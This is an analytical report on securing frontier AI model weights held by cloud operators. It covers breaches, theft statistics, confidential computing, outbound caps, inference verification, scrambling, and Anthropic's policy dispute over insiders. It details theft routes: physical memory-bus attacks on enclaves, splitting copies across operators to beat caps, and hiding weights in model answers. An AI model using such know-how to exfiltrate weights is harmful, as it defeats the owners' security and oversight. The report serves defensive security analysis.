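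Customers have left the model host Fireworks. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* reports that Uber cut its data connections as soon as it learned of the first breach, on 9 October 2026. Cursor switched to other providers to run models, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted its data there.

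These companies could leave quickly because they had alternatives and didn't depend on Fireworks for most of their computing. A frontier lab bound by contracts like Anthropic's would find it much harder to leave a main operator. All three companies also left after the breach, when leaving could no longer protect the data that attackers had taken. Threatening to leave is most useful before a breach, in private negotiations. If a lab has won better security from AWS or CoreWeave this way, neither side has much reason to publicise it.

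### The record of weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although outsiders had reportedly breached AI labs in other ways.

The two earlier leaks that RAND counted were different because the companies had already given the files to outsiders, so neither required a break-in. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and someone posted the files online within about two weeks. An employee of a Mistral customer with early access leaked a compressed version of a model.

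The chance of a leak grows with the number of people who hold the same file. If a lab gives weights to 1,000 researchers and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 63 percent. A cloud operator is much safer than a typical recipient of LLaMA because it has security staff and could lose a contract worth billions. But some of its employees could leak the weights without breaking in.

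The closest case in 2026 is again Fireworks. The company first reported that it had not detected any unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets (林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*). About a month later it confirmed that intruders had reached some customers' incomplete model weights. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, links those incomplete models to the first intrusion, which Fireworks was already investigating when it made its first statement.

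None of these reports identifies the models. Fireworks specialises in running openly available models, so the weights may have been customers' adapted versions of those, and there is no sign that they belonged to a frontier lab. It is also unclear whether the intruders copied complete files or could have used what they saw. The case is close to a confirmed theft of private weights from an operator, but it is weak evidence of how well AWS or Oracle protects Claude or GPT-6.

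In late September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at their weights, according to Alper's Reuters story, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The companies did not immediately comment. Alper writes that few cases of weight theft are known, rather than none, perhaps simply to allow for the earlier leaks.

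### What the absence of known thefts can show

The absence of known thefts limits how high the yearly chance of theft is likely to be. Suppose five labs have each kept weights with four operators for three years, which makes 60 operator-years. This is probably an overestimate, since OpenAI relied on one operator for most of its history. If the chance of theft at each operator were 10 percent a year, and every theft became public, the chance of seeing no thefts would be 0.9 to the power of 60, or 0.2 percent. At 5 percent a year it would be about 5 percent, and at 2 percent a year about 30 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence against 10 percent and some evidence against 5 percent, but it is quite compatible with 2 percent.

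Some thefts never become public, which weakens the evidence further. If outsiders learn of only one theft in four, a true annual rate of 10 percent at each operator appears to be 2.5 percent, and the chance of a record with no known thefts rises to 22 percent. A lab with five independent operators would then face a 41 percent chance of at least one theft each year, with little sign of that risk in the public record.

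Intrusions can go unnoticed for some time even when the stolen data leaves a trace. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, citing Ars Technica, reports that the security researcher HD Moore planted working credentials and web links in nearly two million requests to AI services. Each secret went to one provider in one request, so its use revealed where it had leaked. Moore found signs of compromise at at least three hosting providers. Attackers had used hundreds of the planted AWS keys, some within hours.

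The experiment caught thieves who read customers' requests, but it does not show that they could reach weights. It also detects a thief only if he uses what he stole on someone else's system. A person who runs stolen weights on his own machines contacts neither the lab nor the operator, so there may be nothing to detect after the copy leaves the operator's systems.

The public record is better evidence about criminals than about intelligence services. Someone who steals weights to sell them or post them online has to show them to other people, and the lab may recognise its model. A state that wants to use the model for hacking or research has strong reason to keep the theft secret. Victims discover many breaches through their own logs, which a careful intruder will try to erase.

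Some attackers may not have tried to steal weights, because they had an easier method. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one. It produces only an imitation, but a company can do it by sending ordinary requests through accounts, without breaking into any operator. If labs get better at blocking those requests, the same companies will have more reason to try to steal the weights.

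## Encryption, confidential computing and limits on outbound data

A lab that cannot keep every thief out of its cloud providers can still make the weights harder to read or copy. Encrypted storage does not protect weights once a server has decrypted them to run the model. Confidential computing protects them at that stage through hardware isolation, so a lab could in principle run its model on CoreWeave's machines without CoreWeave's administrators being able to read the weights. A lab can also cap how fast data leaves a site, which slows down a thief who has already reached the weights.

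### Releasing the key to a verified machine

The lab first encrypts the weights on its own systems and keeps the key. The operator receives files that it can store and copy but cannot read.

On the operator's server, the lab's software runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor and memory that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The operator can start and stop the software, but the operator's administrators and programs cannot read or change its memory.

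Recent GPUs extend the protected area beyond the processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the GPU starts in a confidential mode and the hardware encrypts its links to the processor and to other GPUs. The processor and the GPU each produce an attestation, a signed proof of which hardware and software are running, with signatures that lead back to the manufacturers. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted links only after the whole chain of signatures has been verified.

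The lab's key server compares the attestations with a list of versions the lab has approved. If they match, it sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected software can open. That software decrypts the weights and passes them over the encrypted link to the GPU. If an administrator had added a program that copies files, the attestation would not match the list, and the server would not send the key.

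| Step | What protects the weights | What the lab must still trust the operator for |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encryption with the lab's key | Nothing, as far as secrecy goes |
| Start-up | The processor's isolated memory | Keeping people from tampering with the hardware |
| Attestation | Signatures from the chip makers | Nothing, unless the operator made the chip |
| Key release | The lab's list of approved versions | Nothing if the lab runs the key server |
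| Loading the GPUs | Encrypted links | The switches that connect the GPUs |
| Running the model | The GPU blocks reads from outside | Physical security of the building |

AWS has published a working example of key release. Its engineers encrypted an openly available language model with a key in AWS's key service, which decrypts the model only for an isolated environment with a valid attestation. The example uses an ordinary server without an AI accelerator, so it demonstrates the mechanism on a small scale. AWS runs both the server and the key service, so a lab that wants protection from the cloud operator has to keep the key elsewhere.

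### Where trust in the operator remains

A large model needs many GPUs, and the operator manages the switches between them. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examines this arrangement on Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell system in which groups of up to eight GPUs can serve one customer. The customer can verify the processor, the GPUs' confidential mode and the apparent health of the connections. It cannot yet verify the operator's program for configuring the switches, its settings or the routing tables that direct traffic among the GPUs. Encryption on the links should limit what a badly configured switch could reveal, but the customer still has to trust the operator about the configuration.

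Attestation also identifies the software without showing whether it is safe. When a lab rents capacity, it knows which software should be approved. In a cloud-run model service, the operator may use its own engine, as AWS does with Bedrock. The lab would have to review that code and approve every update. Otherwise, attestation would only confirm that the operator is running its own program. Microsoft partly lets others check its Azure confidential inferencing service by publishing a policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

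Even approved software can leak the weights if an attacker misuses it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine individually harmless operations to copy data out of a GPU. Someone who broke into the processor's protected area could try this on Blackwell, because the GPU depends on the processor for its isolation. One remedy is for the chip to check that operations run in an approved order. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does this and also removes the lab's need to trust the processor. Without help from the chip maker, engineers could instead fuse the operations into larger programs and verify that none of these programs leaks weights, alone or in combination.

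Most of this work covers only inference. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference describes how the protected environment disables debugging tools, which an attacker could otherwise use to watch the model run. The paper excludes risks at other stages of a model's life, such as insecure backups. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for confidential computing in training too, where the checkpoints are just as sensitive. Jobs that convert the weights for a new type of chip need the same protection.

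### Physical access

Commercial confidential computing does not cover physical attacks, as Thiergart and colleagues point out. This matters because an operator's technicians can open the servers.

Jain and colleagues explain that a GPU in confidential mode still stores the weights unencrypted in its memory, because decrypting them for every calculation would be far too slow. The hardware instead restricts who may read that memory. An attacker who could probe the memory directly, or bypass the access control through the chip's firmware, could recover the weights.

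In 2025, several academic groups broke the protections of Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments on server processors by attacking the memory bus, which connects a processor to its memory. The attacks required inexpensive equipment and physical access to the machine. In some experiments, the groups also recovered the keys that the hardware uses to sign attestations. Someone with such a key could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, and a lab's key server might then send it the key that decrypts the weights. The chip makers responded that they had not designed these products to withstand physical attacks.

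A remote hacker could not carry out this attack alone, but a corrupt technician or an intelligence service with an agent on the operator's staff might. A lab can make the attack harder by recording the identity of every chip it uses, releasing keys only to those chips and investigating unexpected requests. It still has to rely on the operator's guards, cameras and background checks, which confidential computing was supposed to make less important.

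### What each chip offers

Nvidia has the most complete and best-documented system among the labs' main suppliers.

| System | What it offers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper | Protects one GPU, or a whole group assigned to one customer | In a group, security depends on the connections staying private |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Encrypts links among GPUs, in groups of up to eight on the B300 | The lab cannot verify the switch configuration |
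| Nvidia Vera Rubin | Protects a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors | Links between racks are outside the protected area |
| AMD MI300 with SEV-SNP | Isolates and encrypts virtual machines' memory on AMD's server processors | Little evidence on how far this covers the accelerator |
| AWS Trainium | Runs on Nitro, which AWS designed to keep its own staff out | AWS designs the chip, owns the machine and vouches for both |
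| Google TPU | No confidential mode in the chip, according to one blog | Whoever controls the server may be able to read the weights |

Vera Rubin extends the protection to as much hardware as a frontier model is likely to need. NVIDIA calls it the first trusted execution environment to cover an entire rack, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among the rack's processors and GPUs. A rack can hold a complete copy of a large model, so a lab could run inference without sending readable weights outside the protected area. Training is harder to protect because a run like GPT-6 Astra's spreads across more than a thousand racks. Jain and colleagues note that NVIDIA's confidential computing does not encrypt traffic between racks, so the lab would have to encrypt it separately.

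Checking a whole rack is also more complicated than checking one GPU. In a June talk at the CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing, Nvidia listed attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single system among the challenges. The chips are only now reaching customers, so outsiders have had little time to test Nvidia's solution.

Several of the labs' suppliers plan to offer confidential computing. TechEDT's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists CoreWeave, Lambda, Microsoft Azure, Nscale and SpaceXAI among the cloud providers adopting Nvidia's version. AWS, Google Cloud and Oracle are not on the list, though it may be incomplete. Some customers of the listed providers may also leave the feature off. According to Jain and colleagues, most inference runs without confidential computing, partly because it adds roughly 10 to 20 percent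 to response times. They were proposing a different defence, so they had a reason to stress the slowdown. *The Serialized Bridge* reports that on Hopper the slowdown was small for work that mostly involves calculation and larger for work that moves a lot of data between processor and GPU. Even a small loss matters to a lab that is already short of machines. If confidential mode cut throughput by 10 percent, the 670-rack fleet in the earlier example would lose the work of 67 racks.

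It is less clear whether AMD's MI300 accelerator has a confidential mode comparable to Blackwell's. Gekker and colleagues list the MI300 with SEV-SNP among the hardware already available for confidential computing, but SEV-SNP is a feature of AMD's server processors that protects the memory of virtual machines on the processor. The question will matter more to OpenAI from 2027, when TensorWave is due to start providing it with AMD machines.

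AWS runs its Trainium chips on Nitro, a combination of hardware and software that separates customers' machines from the rest of its cloud. AWS says that by design Nitro gives its staff no way to access customers' data. Rama (2024) reports that researchers from the security firm NCC Group had examined the architecture, and that AWS had said its second-generation Trainium would support an end-to-end encrypted path for AI work. The outside review makes AWS's claims more credible. But a lab that checks a Trainium server relies on AWS's account of a system that AWS designed and runs, whereas the signature for a Blackwell GPU at CoreWeave comes from Nvidia, which does not own the machine. Checking a Trainium server therefore protects the lab well against a single dishonest employee, but much less against AWS itself or a government that could compel it.

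*Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post by elsiejang1, reported that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing in the chip. This is a weak source, and Google may have added the feature since. If TPUs still lack it, this is a large gap for Anthropic, because TPUs account for more than half the value of the compute deals it has named.

### Several schemes at once

Gekker and colleagues report that there is no common standard for attestation, so a lab with mixed hardware has to write and test separate checks for Nvidia, AMD and AWS systems. It also has to keep a list of approved versions for each and revise it whenever the supplier updates its firmware. If a list is out of date, legitimate servers cannot load the model, and engineers under pressure to restore service will be tempted to turn the check off.

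Work on shared methods is at an early stage. In July, the US standards agency NIST (2026) held a workshop on AI data center security that included a talk on multi-party attestation. According to Gekker and colleagues, Microsoft and OpenAI are working on confidential inference for Azure, while Amazon and Anthropic are working on it for AWS. The two projects are separate, although each lab uses both clouds.

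The benefit of protecting only some operators depends on the attacker. Suppose confidential computing cuts the annual chance of theft from 2 to 1 percent at each of three operators with Nvidia chips, while the chance stays at 2 percent at one operator with Trainium and one with TPUs. If the risks are independent, the annual chance of at least one theft falls from 9.6 to 6.8 percent. That is a worthwhile improvement against attackers who strike at random. But a spy who chooses his target will pick one of the two operators where protection hasn't improved, so the improvements at the other three don't reduce the risk from him.

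The same applies within a single cluster. Jain and colleagues point out that one machine without confidential computing breaks the protection if it helps run the model.

### Outbound limits

Confidential computing makes it harder for a thief to read the weights. An outbound limit, which caps how much data can leave a system in a given time, makes it harder to take them away. The limit works because the weights are much larger than the text a model produces. At 10 megabits per second, a two-terabyte model would take about 18.5 days to copy out.

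A thief who has broken into five operators could copy a different fifth of the file from each and put the pieces together afterwards. If each operator caps its own outbound data at 10 megabits per second, the thief would have the whole model in 3.7 days.

| Cap at each operator | Data out per day | Two terabytes from one operator | Two terabytes from five at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 10.8 GB | 185 days | 37 days |
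| 10 megabits per second | 108 GB | 18.5 days | 3.7 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 1,080 GB | 1.9 days | 8.9 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 108,000 GB | 27 minutes | 5.3 minutes |

A thief who compressed the weights first would need less time in every case, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) show in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

The lab can remove the advantage a thief gains from drawing on five operators by dividing one outbound cap among them. An operator that serves a fifth of the users needs only about a fifth of the outbound capacity. At 2 megabits per second each, a thief with access to all five would need 18.5 days, the same as with one operator and the full cap. A thief with access to only one would need 93 days, so spreading the work this way slows down most thieves. In practice each operator needs some room for busy periods, so the five caps will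 add up to more than one shared cap would.

A slow theft also gives defenders more time to notice. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is 5 percent, a thief who needs 18.5 days has a 39 percent chance of finishing unnoticed, and one who needs 3.7 days has an 83 percent chance. But a thief drawing from five operators has to avoid five security teams. If each team independently has a 5 percent chance of noticing him each day, his chance of finishing unnoticed in 3.7 days falls back to 39 percent. The extra chance of detection helps only if the first operator to notice tells the lab quickly and the lab can cut off the other four. The delays after the Fireworks breach suggest that this is difficult.

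A cap on outbound data must leave enough bandwidth to serve customers. At about four bytes of text per token, 10 megabits per second allows roughly 300,000 tokens a second before overhead. That is enough for a small service, but large inference providers send out hundreds of gigabytes a day, and 1,000 gigabytes a day requires an average of 93 megabits per second. Images, audio and video need far more. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the traffic by processing results before they leave, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. They also acknowledge that a cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs.

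A cap on outbound data has to count traffic on every route out of the site. Limiting only the answers sent to customers achieves little if a thief can send the weights through a backup service or the operator's maintenance network. The cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk.

A cap on outbound data at the site that trained a model slows the lab's own releases. Sending a two-terabyte model to four other operators through a 10-megabit-per-second link would take 74 days, by which time the lab might have a newer model ready. The lab could raise the cap for each release, but a thief could then wait for a release to copy the weights out. Thiergart and colleagues propose moving large transfers on encrypted physical media, which the lab would have to guard on the way to each operator.

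An outbound limit needs the operator's cooperation wherever the operator controls the network. A lab can set a limit in its own software at a rented site, but an attacker who takes over the operator's control plane could bypass it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if the other defences fail. When the cloud operator runs the model service, the lab's model also shares network equipment with the operator's other products, so a separate limit for the model would probably require the operator to redesign part of the service.

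### Checking answers against a second run

With a tight cap on outbound data, a thief might hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary answers. The thief would take over a server that runs the model, make it choose slightly different words to carry the data, and collect the answers through customer accounts.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose detecting weight theft by rerunning some of the requests sent to a model. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but a starting number called a seed determines the random choices, so a second server with the same model, prompt and seed should produce almost the same answer. Small differences remain because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. In their experiments, these differences left the next token uncertain only about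 2 percent of the time.

The system that receives customers' requests logs each prompt, answer and seed. An isolated server with a trusted copy of the model then checks a random sample of the answers. Checking all the tokens in an answer together takes much less compute than generating them one at a time. If too many tokens are ones the model would have been unlikely to choose, the security team investigates.

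Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. For the largest, they calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the outgoing data without being detected, with a false-alarm rate below 1 percent. This makes the theft at least 200 times slower. For a one-terabyte model at a provider sending out one terabyte a day, the minimum time rises from about one day to more than 200 days.

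If the same ratio held for a frontier model, stealing two terabytes through a 10-megabit cap would take about ten years from one operator, or two years from five operators simultaneously. Most models would be obsolete by then. But if one of the five did not run the check, the thief could steal all two terabytes from that operator in 18.5 days.

In their estimate, Rinberg and colleagues assume that the checking server and the logs are secure, that the thief cannot predict which answers the server will check, and that he has no other way to get data out. They do not try to stop someone with unrestricted physical access. The method also requires another copy of the weights on the checking server, and that copy needs protection. A lab with several types of chip would probably need a matching checker for each, because chips of different types round numbers differently, which could hide stolen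 data or cause false alarms.

Where the lab rents capacity, it can install most of this itself, as long as it keeps the logs out of reach of anyone who controls the servers. Where the cloud provider runs the model service, the lab needs much more cooperation, because the provider would have to run the checks or give the lab access to conversations that customers expect the provider to keep private.

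### Scrambling and marking the weights

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues developed to scramble weights in GPU memory, works without the operator's help. It adds about 300 lines of code to widely used programs for running models. It loads the model's layers in a random order and scatters the pieces of each layer across the GPU's memory, while the layout still appears orderly to the program running the model. It also fills the link between processor and GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone trying to copy memory through it.

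Without CloakLM, the researchers rebuilt models of up to 11 gigabytes from raw memory in about eight hours. With it, they could not rebuild even a 64-megabyte model in that time. CloakLM's extra traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to over eight minutes. In a separate test, the researchers simulated an attacker recording traffic on the link. CloakLM reduced the accuracy of the copied model, a simple two-way classifier, from about 90 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

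Loading a model with 30 billion weights took about 36 seconds longer with CloakLM. The test lasted only eight hours, while an intelligence service could spend months on the same problem. The tests also used models far smaller than two terabytes. CloakLM is better suited to stopping a spy with a recording device than to stopping a hacker who has taken over the server. If a cloud provider runs the model service, the provider would have to install CloakLM.

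A lab can also mark the weights to recognise them after a theft. Brown and colleagues tested forensic watermarks, hidden patterns in the weights that identify the model's owner, and found them cheap and effective. A lab with several operators could put a different watermark in each one's copy to identify which copy leaked. The operator does not have to do anything, but the lab has to obtain the stolen model to read the watermark, which is unlikely if a government is using the model in secret.

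### Sealed modules for weights

The most ambitious proposal, from Gekker and colleagues, is a secure weight module. This tamper-resistant device would store the weights, perform every calculation on them, and erase itself if someone tried to break in. It would have no operating system and would accept only a few commands, mainly requests to run the model. The weights would sit in a part of the chip that the device could write to only once, with no path for copying them to the part that handles users' requests.

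Banks and cloud companies already use similar devices, called hardware security modules, to protect encryption keys. Their chips are fairly simple, whereas a secure weight module would need something close to a full GPU. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a performance loss of less than 10 percent. They cite leading firms' estimates that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they expect the complete module to be several years from production.

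Confidential computing also can't stop every leak, because the model still has to answer questions. A thief could collect enough answers to train an imitation, as US agencies accused several Chinese companies of doing. Gekker and colleagues consider this kind of copying an open problem for many uses of AI. They also want labs to decide early who would hold the keys, since the manufacturer controls them by default in today's trusted execution environments.

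The operator would install the modules and supply power, cooling and network connections, but the lab would no longer have to trust the operator's technicians with readable weights. The lab would need modules on every machine that runs the model. If the modules worked, each additional operator would add much less risk than it does today, but a flaw in their design could expose the weights at every operator that used them.

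## What labs have promised about weights on other companies' machines

In May 2025 Anthropic published a list of attackers, including corporate espionage teams, who should be unable to steal the weights of its most capable model. Amazon and Google, which both build competing models, were already running Claude on their machines, and Microsoft announced in November that it would too. That month Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, because an executive at any of the three companies could have the weights taken.

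### The ASL-3 security standard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for handling dangerous models. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections apply to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first used them for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

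According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the security half of the standard requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy defines which attackers this covers.

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | State programs that target Anthropic specifically |
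| Terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks on unknown flaws |
| Corporate espionage teams | Sophisticated insiders |
| Basic insiders | Insiders working for a state |
| State programs that use broad, untargeted methods | |

Anthropic said it left out the strongest outside attackers because it expected its tests to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous than they already were. The attackers it did include resemble RAND's third class, except that RAND's class includes insiders in general.

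A footnote in the policy classifies insiders by their access to systems that process model weights. A basic insider has no access and cannot request any. A sophisticated insider has standing access or can request it for a limited time. An engineer who can request an hour on a server that holds the weights therefore counts as sophisticated, even if she knows little about hacking.

Anthropic had widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change therefore seems to have removed from scope an engineer who planned to sell the weights for her own profit.

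When Anthropic made this exclusion, it already required two-person approval for access to the weights, with permissions that expired automatically. But it no longer promised in its policy that these measures would be enough to stop such an engineer.

The standard also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the criteria in a partner's environment, where the safeguards might be different. Anthropic said partners must put equivalent controls in place, including multi-factor authentication, logical separation, audit logs, penetration tests, approval of access, and protection against the partners' own insiders. Its list of possible attacks also included attacks on cloud infrastructure providers. However, Anthropic did not publish evidence of how any individual partner met these requirements.

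### The argument that an operator could take the weights

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Habryka reasoned that a lab's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. Claude was available in many AWS and Google Cloud regions, so he concluded that its weights sat in many ordinary data centers. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic had cameras there or access logs that the operator could not alter.

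If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered the company's corporate espionage team to get the weights, the team could change an access log, or redirect network traffic so that a new copy of the model started on a machine of its choosing. It would then have as much physical access to that machine as it wanted. Habryka argued that a competent team could extract the weights from there without much difficulty, although the business and reputational risk would be large.

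As with GPT-6 Astra on AWS, the number of regions where customers can call a model is a poor guide to how many data centers hold it, but the argument requires only one. The academic attacks on server processors, which needed only cheap equipment and physical access, support the last step of the argument.

Habryka had less evidence about the operators' other defences. He pointed to Anthropic's paper on confidential inference, which recommends measures that most data centers lack, and inferred that Anthropic's suppliers lacked them too. But Anthropic could have negotiated special arrangements, or an operator's internal controls could make it hard for even an executive to act unnoticed. A theft involving several technicians and a falsified log would also leave many witnesses. Any such arrangements and controls, if they exist, are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they would stop the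 theft.

He also considered whether the policy already excluded these companies as part of the roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources. He thought it did not, because someone with physical access doesn't need new attacks on unknown flaws, and because a group that included Amazon and Google would have to include far more than ten organisations.

Habryka estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had a team capable of stealing a competitor's weights. He thought there was about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He expected such an attempt to cause a scandal on the scale of Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

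If the three companies were equally likely to try and decided independently, a 6 percent chance overall would mean about 2 percent for each. Habryka's figure covers only attempts by this route, not the total chance of theft. No such attempt has come to light since he wrote, but that is hardly evidence against him, since a 6 percent forecast already makes a year without an attempt by far the most likely result.

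In a postscript about the new arrangement with Microsoft, Habryka suggested that Anthropic might now be exposed to many attackers weaker than a state, because he understood Microsoft's data center security to be substantially worse than Amazon's or Google's. He was "really not confident" of this. He objected that Anthropic was not doing what it had promised, but he did not call its choice of operators especially reckless. He wanted people to stop relying on labs to hold themselves to such policies.

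### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including the cloud. He said it had made no exceptions for the deployments Habryka named, and that he could not discuss specific partners.

Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the operators could extract the weights even if a senior executive approved it. He agreed that, if so, Anthropic would be keeping its promise. Clinton replied briefly that the 14 May change, which had excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern, and he made further comments off the record. Clinton's first reply had described protection that applied everywhere, but his second relied on an exclusion. He did not directly answer whether the theft was possible in either reply.

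Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said more plainly that the May change put the threat out of scope, which he considered a separate point from Clinton's about security at cloud partners. He also doubted that the threat was realistic. He did not think these companies had teams dedicated to stealing from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable.

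Karnofsky's main concern at this level of capability was that individuals or small groups of terrorists might use a stolen model to make weapons. Security that stops most opportunistic thieves would be enough for that. Amazon's executives have no obvious interest in making a biological weapon, so on this view their access adds little to the danger that ASL-3 was meant to reduce. This is a good argument about which threats matter most, but a weaker explanation of why corporate espionage teams were on the list, since competitors' spies have no obvious interest in making such weapons either.

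### Who counts as an insider

The two sides agreed on many of the facts, including that operators hold Claude's weights and that some of their staff can access the machines. Whether this breaks the policy depends on whether an operator's employee counts as an insider or an outside spy.

Habryka read "insiders" as Anthropic's employees and, at most, its contractors. He reported that the 5 to 15 people he had asked, many with some background in cybersecurity, agreed. Karnofsky cited a CISA definition under which an insider can be anyone an organisation has given authorised access. He thought this a natural category because defending against anyone with legitimate access raises the same problems, and a company has its own reasons to keep that group small and vetted.

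Later in the exchange, Karnofsky said he had been thinking of sophisticated insiders as people authorised to access the weights themselves. The footnote refers to access to *systems that process* weights, and he was unsure why Anthropic had worded it that way. The distinction matters for operators because a technician who replaces failed parts in a server at Google has access to a system that processes weights but no permission to read them.

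| Meaning of "sophisticated insider" | Is an operator's executive or technician in scope? | What Anthropic would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff with access | Yes, as part of a corporate espionage team | That the operator could not take the weights |
| Anyone with access to systems that process weights | No | Nothing about these people |
| Anyone authorised to access the weights | Yes, unless the operator's staff have that permission | That physical access alone is not enough to take the weights |

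Habryka estimated that a definition broad enough to include operators' staff would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the readers he had consulted expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to weights, and that he expected more people inside Anthropic than outside it to meet the definition. Habryka answered that authorisation did not matter when the risk came from people willing to commit a crime.

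Karnofsky's clarification brings most of the operator's staff back into scope, so the remaining dispute is over whether they could take the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against partners' employees who had physical access but no authorised access to the weights, though he said that the decision was not his and that he did not know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners. He guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but he was not confident. Habryka, who was not certain either, thought that a large number of senior people at Google could probably do it.

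Habryka has the better case on the wording. The policy's list names "internal employees", and the standard deals with partners' environments under a separate heading, which would be odd if partners' staff were already insiders. But the wording is not conclusive. One commenter pointed out that RAND's report gives company employees as an *example* of insider threats, which implies that there are others, although the report mentions only employees almost everywhere it discusses insider threats. Habryka said he was 75 percent confident that a neutral third party would agree with him.

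The definition also determines what the promise covers when a lab adds an operator. If the promise excludes people with access to the machines, whichever company employs them, every new operator adds its technicians and administrators to the group that Anthropic has not promised to stop. Anthropic could go from three operators to eight, greatly increase the number of people who might steal the weights, and still meet its standard. Under Habryka's reading, Anthropic would have to prove that it is protected against each new operator too.

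Habryka suggested that Anthropic write an explicit exception for major compute providers, use a different word, or define "insider". Karnofsky said he would argue for clarifying or revising the policy in its next version.

### Anthropic's promises in 2026

The next version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite that separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and keeps that division.

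Anthropic still promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections. The part of the policy that sets out this plan mentions some security controls and links to the May 2025 announcement, but does not repeat the list of attackers. The corresponding recommendation for the industry is that individuals and fairly small teams should not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing weights. This is close to the concern Karnofsky described and puts less emphasis on spying by a competitor.

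For more dangerous models, the gap between Anthropic's plan and its recommendation is larger.

| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace scarce experts in developing new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more types of use | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
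| Automate AI research, or greatly speed it up | Ambitious security research projects and full logging of its critical AI development work | Roughly SL4, and protection even against insiders with the highest level of access |

Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own. It has published its own security goals in a roadmap and describes them as public targets, not hard commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the company will report on whether it meets them and says that failing to do so would "reflect poorly" on it.

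Under Anthropic's recommendation for automated research, companies bound by a credible safety regime for the whole industry "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". If Amazon, Google and Microsoft all accepted such a regime, the recommended standard would not require a lab to defend its weights against them, even if they held copies. Until then, they presumably remain among the actors a lab should consider. This rule is clearer than the word "insider", but it depends on a regime that does not yet exist.

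In late 2026 Anthropic also announced measures that went beyond its written policy. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the safeguards around its weights. It also set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. These should make outside hacking harder, but how much they reduce the risk from an operator depends on who runs the machines and who can enter the building.

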